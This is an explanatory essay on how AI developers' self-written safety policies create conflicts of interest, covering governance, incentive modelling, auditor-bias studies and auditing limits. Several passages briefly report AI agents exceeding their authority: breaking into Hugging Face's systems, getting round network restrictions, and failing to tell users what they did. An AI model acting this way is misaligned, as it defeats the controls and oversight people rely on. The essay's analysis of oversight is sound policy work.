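# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write and interpret their own safety policies, and what external review can do about them

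## What an AI developer's safety policy is and who decides under it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Many of these companies publish a safety policy, which describes how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies mostly cover catastrophes, while other documents cover everyday faults such as biased answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars.

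Each developer writes its own safety policy, and its own staff apply it. The policy can delay a product that the company depends on for revenue, so the people who write and interpret it stand to gain or lose from what they decide.

### Where the policies came from

METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarised it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework on 18 December.

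Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A looser definition would give a higher number, since METR noted in the survey's March 2025 edition that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but didn't count them.

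Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was its fifth since February. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new tier of capability levels to its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack.

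### What a policy contains

METR's survey breaks the policies into nine elements, which can be grouped into five categories: the threats the developer will look for, the capability thresholds, the tests, the safeguards and the governance.

Three threats appear most often: a model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. Some developers add others, such as mass persuasion or models that deceive the people overseeing them. Each developer decides which threats to list. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, saying it did not fit the company's own definition of severe harm.

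A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies set such thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Most developers state their thresholds in words like these, but xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

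The tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, and can then order slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they make too little effort. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve policies commit to full elicitation. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability because users keep finding better techniques after release.

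Safeguards are the measures that lower risk: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. All twelve developers describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

In the governance part of its safety policy, the developer says who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. That officer also makes the judgement calls on what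 the policy means.

### Six decisions, one company

To apply a policy to a real model, someone has to decide how to write the rule, how to test the model, how to interpret the result, whether the safeguards are sufficient, what to disclose and, eventually, how to amend the rule.

Calder, an invented developer, has trained a model called Calder 3 and wants to sell it from March. Its safety policy, which its staff drafted a year earlier, requires stronger safeguards once a model gives a novice "meaningful" help towards a known biological weapon. In January the company's evaluation team runs two tests. In the first, Calder 3 answers 78 per cent of a set of laboratory questions correctly, which is above the 75 per cent the team had set as its warning mark. The second is a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Forty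 novices plan a laboratory procedure, half with Calder 3 and half with a search engine. Those with the model do somewhat better, but chance could explain the difference. A larger trial would settle the matter but would take until May.

A committee of senior staff now has one result that points to danger and one that doesn't, so as a precaution it treats the threshold as crossed. The policy then requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk. In Calder's own tests, a filter stops 97 per cent of dangerous requests. The committee calls this sufficient, and the chief executive agrees. Calder 3 goes on sale in March with a system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards. Calder includes the 97 per cent figure but leaves out the kinds of request that got through, because describing them would help attackers. In June the staff, tired of arguing over "meaningful",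 change the word to "substantial". Calder 4 gets the same scores in the autumn, and the committee finds that it has not crossed the threshold.

Nobody at Calder lied, and each step had a respectable reason. But a government minister who reads the system card is relying on Calder's judgement at every step, and can't see how someone else would have decided the close cases.

Real policies spread the decisions over more people, nearly all of them inside the company:

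| Decision | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | Staff develop threat models and thresholds; the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models |
| Testing the model | Internal experts assess the risks and draft the risk report | Staff run the tests; outside testers join if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible |
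| Interpreting the result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Judging the safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides |
| Disclosing | Company publishes a redacted report and aims to justify each redaction briefly | Company publishes results and reasoning, and may redact or summarise |
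| Amending the rule | Same route as writing it | Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates |

The partial exception is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects some of the company's directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy. The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway. Anthropic can also use outside reviewers, but it has to do so only if either the Trust asks, or a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report has significant redactions. The reviewers comment on the report but cannot block a release.

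OpenAI made several of these decisions in sequence for Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the threshold met. The 2025 framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI also decides when it has done so. The rating alone therefore does not determine what happens to a model. In November, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same Critical rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

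It can be hard to tell whether an amendment loosens or tightens a policy, even with both texts side by side. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) explained that it revised the threshold in May to track the threat more closely. Under the current wording, a model must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The threshold now seems to require a more capable model but less severe harm. Whether it is easier to meet than the old one depends on the model, and Anthropic's own staff will decide whether a model meets it.

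### Conflict of interest and bad faith

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on has a private stake that could sway it, whether or not it does. For example, a judge has a conflict when a company she owns shares in comes before her, and she steps aside because nobody else can check whether the shares would affect her ruling.

Anthropic applies this idea to its outside reviewers. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These rules apply even if nobody suspects a particular reviewer of dishonesty. Anyone on Anthropic's payroll would fail the test, including the two people who make the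 final determination.

Bad faith means knowingly giving a false judgement, for instance by burying a test result. Proving it requires evidence of what people knew and intended, while a conflict of interest can be shown from their position alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has distinguished the two. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he also says he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the policy. Both statements can be true, though the second comes from someone who worked on the policy.

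Companies do sometimes decide against their commercial interest or report their own failings. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The list is fairly good evidence of candour, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The longer interval may well be the better rule, but it also eased a requirement that the company had just missed.

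### The case for letting developers write the rules

The main argument for the arrangement is that developers know their systems best. Their staff trained the models and know how they fail. Developers also have versions of the models that outsiders normally lack. OpenAI, for example, runs its capability tests on a variant that almost never refuses a dangerous request. An ordinary version's refusals would hide what the model can do, so a regulator working from the public product would write worse tests.

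The other consideration is how fast the technology changes. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. If the company can't do this for its own models, a legislature has little chance of doing it in a statute that must last for years. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these policies, criticises self-regulation but grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead. She also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that California's law on frontier AI may be stronger because it prescribes so little, as the technology changes too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards. Lawmakers have largely followed this approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as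 a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The argument is strong for drafting thresholds and designing tests, which mostly require technical knowledge, but much weaker for the remaining decisions. Knowing how a model works does not determine how much risk the public should bear or how much the public should be told about it. Gallagher compares the situation to accounting. A company knows its own books better than anyone, yet in the United States a separate nonprofit board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that board. The comparison makes the prospects for AI look somewhat better than they are, because accountants have had far longer to agree on what to measure. Anthropic doesn't defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement. Its policy says the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue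 that their models are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

How far expertise favours the developers also depends on how much skill and access outsiders have, and both have grown. In November 2026, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, the company began letting outside evaluators work within it. Four bodies do much of the outside testing:

- METR, besides proposing the policies, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete alone, and reviews developers' arguments about risk.
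- Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on standards.

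## Why a developer gains from judging itself leniently

Calder, the invented developer, decided in January that a set of test scores crossed a threshold, and in the autumn that the same scores did not. Changing one word in its policy made the later reading possible, but doesn't explain why the company would want it. A small decision model, in which all figures are illustrative, helps explain the motive.

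### A model of the decision

Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring the threshold crossed costs the developer *C*, mostly in delayed sales and extra safeguards, and the developer pays this even if the model turns out to be harmless. Let *L* be the loss to expect if the model has crossed the threshold and the developer doesn't declare it. *L* is an average, because many dangerous models might do no great damage and a few might do an enormous amount. Declaring pays when

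*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

Suppose *C* is $1 billion. If a disaster would cost Calder $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, Calder does best by declaring once *p* passes 20 per cent. But if society as a whole, Calder included, would lose $100 billion, the right cut-off is 1 per cent.

The conflict of interest arises between 1 and 20 per cent. Below that range, nobody should want a declaration, and above it even a selfish developer makes one. At 10 per cent, declaring saves Calder an expected $0.5 billion but costs it $1 billion, so it keeps quiet, even though the declaration would save society an expected $10 billion. Calder and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether Calder should make the declaration even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

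The range is wide because 95 per cent of the loss in this example falls on other people. Other people would realistically bear a large share of the harms that safety policies cover, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe harms.

The model leaves a lot out, and some of the omissions favour the developer. Delay deprives users of a product that might help them, which is a cost to society that *C* doesn't include. Reputation matters too: if a scandal would drive away customers and recruits, the developer bears more of the loss than the lawsuits alone suggest. The model also assumes that declaring prevents the whole loss, though real safeguards can fail. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

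| Assumption | Calder declares above | Society would want it to declare above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 1% |
| Users lose $4 billion of benefits during the delay | 20% | 5% |
| A scandal would cost Calder a further $15 billion | 5% | 1% |
| Safeguards prevent only half the loss | 40% | 2% |

The two cut-offs differ in every row, but the gap can be small. If the model included both the lost benefits and the scandal, the two cut-offs would meet at 5 per cent. The model therefore shows that a developer gains from leniency whenever enough of the harm would fall on outsiders, but it doesn't prove that developers are too lenient.

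A real committee is also unlikely to write "20 per cent" into its minutes. Its members will argue about what the tests show, so the pressure will affect their estimate of *p*. If the evidence supports 25 per cent and they persuade themselves that it is 15, they will keep quiet when even Calder's own interest called for a declaration.

### Why rivals make delay more expensive

Suppose every developer had to wait the same three months. Most of Calder's customers would wait too, and the delay might cost it $0.4 billion. If rivals could keep selling, some customers would leave for good, and the cost would rise to $1 billion. Calder's cut-off would then rise from 8 per cent to 20 per cent, though its model is equally dangerous in both cases. Society's cut-off should hardly change, because a sale that moves from Calder to a rival is a loss mainly to Calder.

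Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave this kind of reason for loosening the company's policy. Gallagher quotes him telling *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also reports that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers of computing power behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that cut into returns. In their view, even founders who care about safety have to act much like profit maximisers or lose the money that keeps them at the frontier.

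A developer can also argue that holding back would achieve little because its rivals would still cause most of the harm. If other companies' models would cause 80 per cent of the expected harm anyway, a declaration by Calder saves society $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and the right cut-off rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. This argument can be sound, but every developer can make it about the others, and the developer making it also estimates how dangerous the others are. Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. GovAI thought that relying on this clause would have created an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

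Anthropic goes further and says that if it fell behind, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI accepts that the collective problem is real, but says Anthropic should then be lobbying harder for rules that bind everyone. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now makes a similar call for joint action by the leading developers, together with government measures that "shift incentives". In the model, a rule that holds everyone back slows the field and also reduces what each company loses by delaying, so each has less to lose from an honest declaration.

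### The pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, described this pressure from the inside in February 2026. Under the previous version, a model that crossed certain higher thresholds would have needed safeguards that he saw no plausible way to build in time without a pause that might last years. He felt pressure both to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and to judge that the safeguards were on track. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's official reasons for changing the policy was that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences for the company are so severe.

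This is good evidence that the pressure existed, because the admission is awkward for a company to publish. But Karnofsky was arguing for a less demanding policy and cited the pressure as one of his reasons, so the evidence isn't perfectly neutral.

His other statement, that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, is harder to weigh. He may well be right, since he had seen the decisions up close, as few outsiders had. But someone whose judgement had shifted under pressure would probably believe the same thing.

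Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause, so a declaration now has milder consequences for the developer, which should make it easier for staff to be frank. But a declaration also triggers less protection. Any developer that judges itself faces this trade-off, because milder consequences reduce the pressure to distort the judgement but also make an accurate judgement less useful.

### Why honest people lean too

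So far, this section has assumed that the developer acts to maximize profit. The people on a safety committee mostly don't, and many of them presumably took the job because they worry about catastrophe. Research on auditors suggests that good motives may not be enough to prevent lenient judgments. Like committee members, auditors apply loosely worded rules to a company that pays them, and outsiders rely on their conclusions.

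Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five problems that US accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that they were the external auditor of the company in question, and the rest that they were advising an outside investor. All of them then decided whether to accept the company's accounts. Those assigned to audit the company accepted them 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those advising the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 4 per cent of such experiments (p = .037).

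Eight percentage points is modest, but only a few lines of text differed, and the auditors had no real client, no fee and nobody to justify themselves to. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, when the researchers asked for the auditors' own valuations, the tilt towards the client was too small to be statistically significant.

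The researchers then tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their side, the advisers estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenter would see their answer. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million figure from a panel of eight finance and accounting professors.

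The sellers' advisers privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role might have affected their estimates, but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were on average $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a further experiment with another 112 people, 57 per cent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

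The method of payment made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates. Those on a fixed fee gained nothing from favouring their side but still favoured it. If this carries over to AI companies, taking away an employee's shares wouldn't make her neutral about her employer's model. But the sums at stake were only a few dollars, so we can't infer from the experiment how a shareholding worth millions affects judgement.

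Separate research on bargaining supports the same conclusion. In 1995 Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had people negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was seeking $100,000 from a driver. Both sides had the same 27 pages of testimony, but people who knew which side they were on interpreted it in their own favour and were more likely to reach deadlock. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

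*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a paper on the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, concludes that attempts to deter the bias are "doomed to failure". This seems too strong. None of the people in the experiments above faced punishment for fraud, so the results can't show that punishment fails. None of them worked on AI safety either, and a person who fears a catastrophe may lean towards caution. The effect of unclear rules does seem likely to carry over to AI developers. The researchers deliberately chose problems without a clear answer, and a threshold that depends on "meaningful" help leaves at least as much room for biased judgement.

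### What pulls the other way

Concern for reputation can be strong enough to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, which customers want, so OpenAI was giving up something of commercial value. The company had also stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got round its network restrictions on 20 September. That halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

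A developer that cared only about sales would have made neither decision, but OpenAI made both under unusual scrutiny. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Customers would also have noticed the fault quickly, because an agent that exceeds its instructions does so on their computers. Concern for reputation does much less to discourage a lenient judgment about biological weapons, because outsiders cannot tell it from a correct one, possibly for years.

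Liability is supposed to work even when customers don't notice. If courts could make Calder pay for the whole $100 billion, its cut-off would fall to 1 per cent and the conflict would disappear. In practice, Calder may not have $100 billion, and a victim would have to trace the harm to its model. California is testing what the courts can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The suit makes carelessness more expensive for every developer, whatever the court decides. Fines add little because California's frontier AI law caps them at $1 million per violation.

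One objection to relying on any of these penalties is psychological. In discussing their experiments, Moore and colleagues argue that the influence of a professional role is often immediate and certain, while legal punishment is often distant and uncertain. Auditors, for example, know their clients personally but not the investors who rely on their reports. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors accurate, but doubt that the two pressures happen to cancel out. There is little reason to expect that they would in AI.

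Staff are better placed than a court to act in time. Beaumont attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and GovAI notes that employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted risk reports. This is a real check, because colleagues who know the model can spot a weak argument. But it works only if they are willing to object, and like the advisers in the experiment, they work for one side of the dispute.

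### Who inside the company can stop a release

An internal committee could correct for all this if its members had little to gain from a release and the power to prevent one. The three largest developers with safety policies differ in how much committee members stand to gain from a release and in how much power they have to prevent it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and can only make recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, has more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. The committee's chair at the time, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business.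 On paper, then, a fairly independent committee can veto a release. How effective that veto is depends on the committee's information, most of which has to come from people who report to management.

The two people who ordinarily decide whether Anthropic releases a model are both employees. The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial stake in the company, but the policy lets the Trust and the board block a release only when the risk report relies on what competitors are doing. The board can still overrule the chief executive, as any board can, but the policy doesn't require it to review each release. When version 3.0 of the policy appeared, GovAI suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level, and thought this would be a relatively small burden on the company.

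Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after a company governance body found the safety argument adequate. The bodies it named to review such cases included the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, both led by Google DeepMind executives. The councils can therefore refuse a release, but their members work for the same company as the people asking for it.

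Management can also reorganise the staff on whom these bodies depend. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied it. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cyberattack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The new arrangement may work just as well, and specialists may even do the assessments better. But OpenAI needed nobody's permission to make the change, whereas its agreement with the two attorneys general makes the board committee's veto much harder to remove.

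## Why these policies are hard to audit

Bringing in an outside auditor is one obvious remedy when a company judges itself, but auditors of AI safety policies often lack some or all of the advantages that a fire inspector has. When an inspector checks that every floor has two working extinguishers, she applies a rule that was set before she arrived, she has access to the evidence, and the tenants who rely on her certificate understand what it means.

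Even the rule an auditor checks against may not be fixed in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI described those safeguards in September 2026, in the same post that designated Astra a Critical model. Astra already existed by then, so an auditor would be checking it against a standard that OpenAI may have written to fit it.

Policies also change while the auditor is at work. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and none of the first four lasted longer than 43 days. An annual review might therefore have to apply five texts, each to a different period, though Anthropic's dated changelog shows which one applied when. OpenAI's position is less clear. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework, but OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October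 to 9 November. Meanwhile, OpenAI has introduced new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, so it may now be using processes that its framework does not require.

### Five tests of the wording

Accountants also audit things other than financial accounts, such as a factory's emissions. Before they start, they check whether the criteria are suitable, using five standard tests:

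- Relevance: do the criteria bear on what readers of the audit need to know?
- Completeness: do they cover everything that could change a reader's decision?
- Reliability: would different competent people who applied them reach much the same answer?
- Neutrality: are they free of a tilt towards one answer?
- Understandability: will readers know what the conclusion means?

Safety policies have most trouble with reliability, meaning whether different assessors would reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack depends partly on whether a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and two good security engineers could disagree about whether a hospital network qualifies. Meta's framework of February 2025 favoured approaches that "adequately mitigate any significant risks that we identify", which leaves Meta to identify the risks, decide which are significant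 and judge whether the mitigation is adequate. Anthropic's recommendations rely on developers making a "strong argument" for safety, and the company concedes that people may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

Putting a number in the clause makes it easier to audit, but only partly, because the developer may estimate the quantity behind the number. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if progress doubles, plausibly because of the automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one year, and it estimates normal progress itself. Because progress compounds, the threshold is the square of the normal yearly factor. An estimate that models normally gain 9-fold a year from extra computing power and better algorithms puts the threshold at about 81-fold, while an estimate of 6-fold puts it at 36-fold.

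The April version of Anthropic's policy compared progress only with the rate the company would have expected without much help from AI. To cross the threshold in the current version, progress must also be double the fastest rate the company has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. An auditor can check that against past records, though the extra condition also makes the threshold harder to cross. OpenAI's equivalent threshold requires AI to deliver a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. The 2024 baseline is fixed, but people can still disagree about what counts as a generation.

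A clause can be reliable but have little relevance. For example, Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. An auditor could confirm this quickly but would learn almost nothing about whether the models are safe. OpenAI's biology threshold is more relevant, partly because it uses a fixed 2021 baseline. If the baseline moved forward every year, each model might add only a little to the one before, and none would ever seem to give "meaningful" help.

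Developers mostly list the dangers they can foresee or measure, so their policies may be incomplete. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions, including that tests can measure it. In February 2025 Google DeepMind based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that foreseeable risks are only part of the total risk. They point out that Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no substantial threat had gone unexamined, yet set aside highly persuasive models as not well enough understood. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's sections on safeguards also mostly don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

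An audit is less neutral when the company being audited controls what counts as a breach. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days of determining that its risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, staff could begin using such a model in January, and the company could reach its determination in May, publish 29 days later and still meet the deadline. Google DeepMind's 2025 rule has a similar weakness, since it requires a company body to find the safety case adequate before general release. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that the body met and approved the case, but the rule gives her no basis for finding that the approval was wrong.

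Understandability is harder to judge, because a clause that is clear by itself can mislead in context. Anthropic's policy has a table with the company's plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Most of the demands for a "strong argument" are in the industry column, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. They bind the company mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. The company's own plans are more modest but sometimes easier to check. For instance, it promises filters for known chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose.

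A reader may not know which document an audit covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore comply with one framework while breaching the other.

### How a weak policy passes an audit

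An outsider can check whether the developer did what its policy requires (a compliance audit) or judge whether the policy, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low (an adequacy review).

Suppose Calder promises to run a biology test before every release and present the result to its senior committee. Its staff write a ten-question quiz, the model gets nine answers right, the committee notes the score, and Calder releases the model the same day. A compliance auditor would pass the company after finding correctly dated copies of the quiz, the score and the minutes. An adequacy reviewer would fail the policy, because a quiz can't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and no score would have stopped the release. Conversely, Anthropic broke its policy when it finished a round of tests three days late, but the delay by itself probably did little to increase the risk.

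Anthropic plans to commission an outside compliance review about once a year, which it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Checking procedure is a sensible task for an auditor and could catch missed deadlines and skipped approvals. But the review won't assess whether Anthropic's models are safe, and members of the public who hear that the company passed might reasonably assume that it did.

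*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) keeps the two questions apart. It offers governments, researchers and campaigners seven criteria, which they can grade from A to F with the help of 21 more specific indicators:

| Question | Criteria | Examples of what graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the policy work if followed? | Credibility, robustness | Evidence linking the measures to lower risk; safety margins in case a test misses something |
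| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Enough money and skill; staff protected from interference by the product team |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clear commitments with reasons; expert reviews and audits |

One especially demanding indicator is that the policy should contain enough detail for a third party to implement it independently, much as a scientific paper should let another laboratory repeat the experiment. If another company's staff had only OpenAI's phrase about hardened targets, they would have to invent their own test.

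Many of the rubric's criteria are abstract, so graders may disagree, and all seven carry equal weight although they are unlikely to be equally important. The paper recommends grading each criterion separately, which at least prevents good marks for clarity from hiding a bad one for credibility. To handle disagreement, it suggests having more than 20 experts grade a policy in a survey, or having a panel grade it, discuss the results and grade it again, though panel members might then defer to the most prominent expert. Auditors would learn more than either group because they could read confidential documents and interview staff, but they would need the company's full cooperation.

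Judging whether a policy is adequate also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and no universal standard exists. Even the definition of a catastrophe varies. The rubric uses a threshold of 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths, while Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense, without a numerical threshold.

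Collman and colleagues reviewed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They consider this the main failing. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt, and they want AI companies to do the same, even if the numbers are guesses. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they probably expect honest numbers to count against the companies.

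Some of the policies reviewed are now out of date. Anthropic's current policy requires each risk report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but it still sets no acceptable level of risk. If the company gave a number, even a guess, an auditor could check whether it had acted consistently with its own estimate, though not how dangerous the model is. She can't check that consistency against a word like "acceptable".

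### What the auditor can't see

Even when a policy is clearly worded, an auditor may not be able to get the evidence. Developers keep many tests unpublished, often for good reasons. A published question can end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed question about pathogens could help an attacker. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the tests, but the public must then trust her description of them. OpenAI's new arrangement for evaluators working inside the company is one attempt to widen access. Its rules cover on-site work, discussions with employees and publication.

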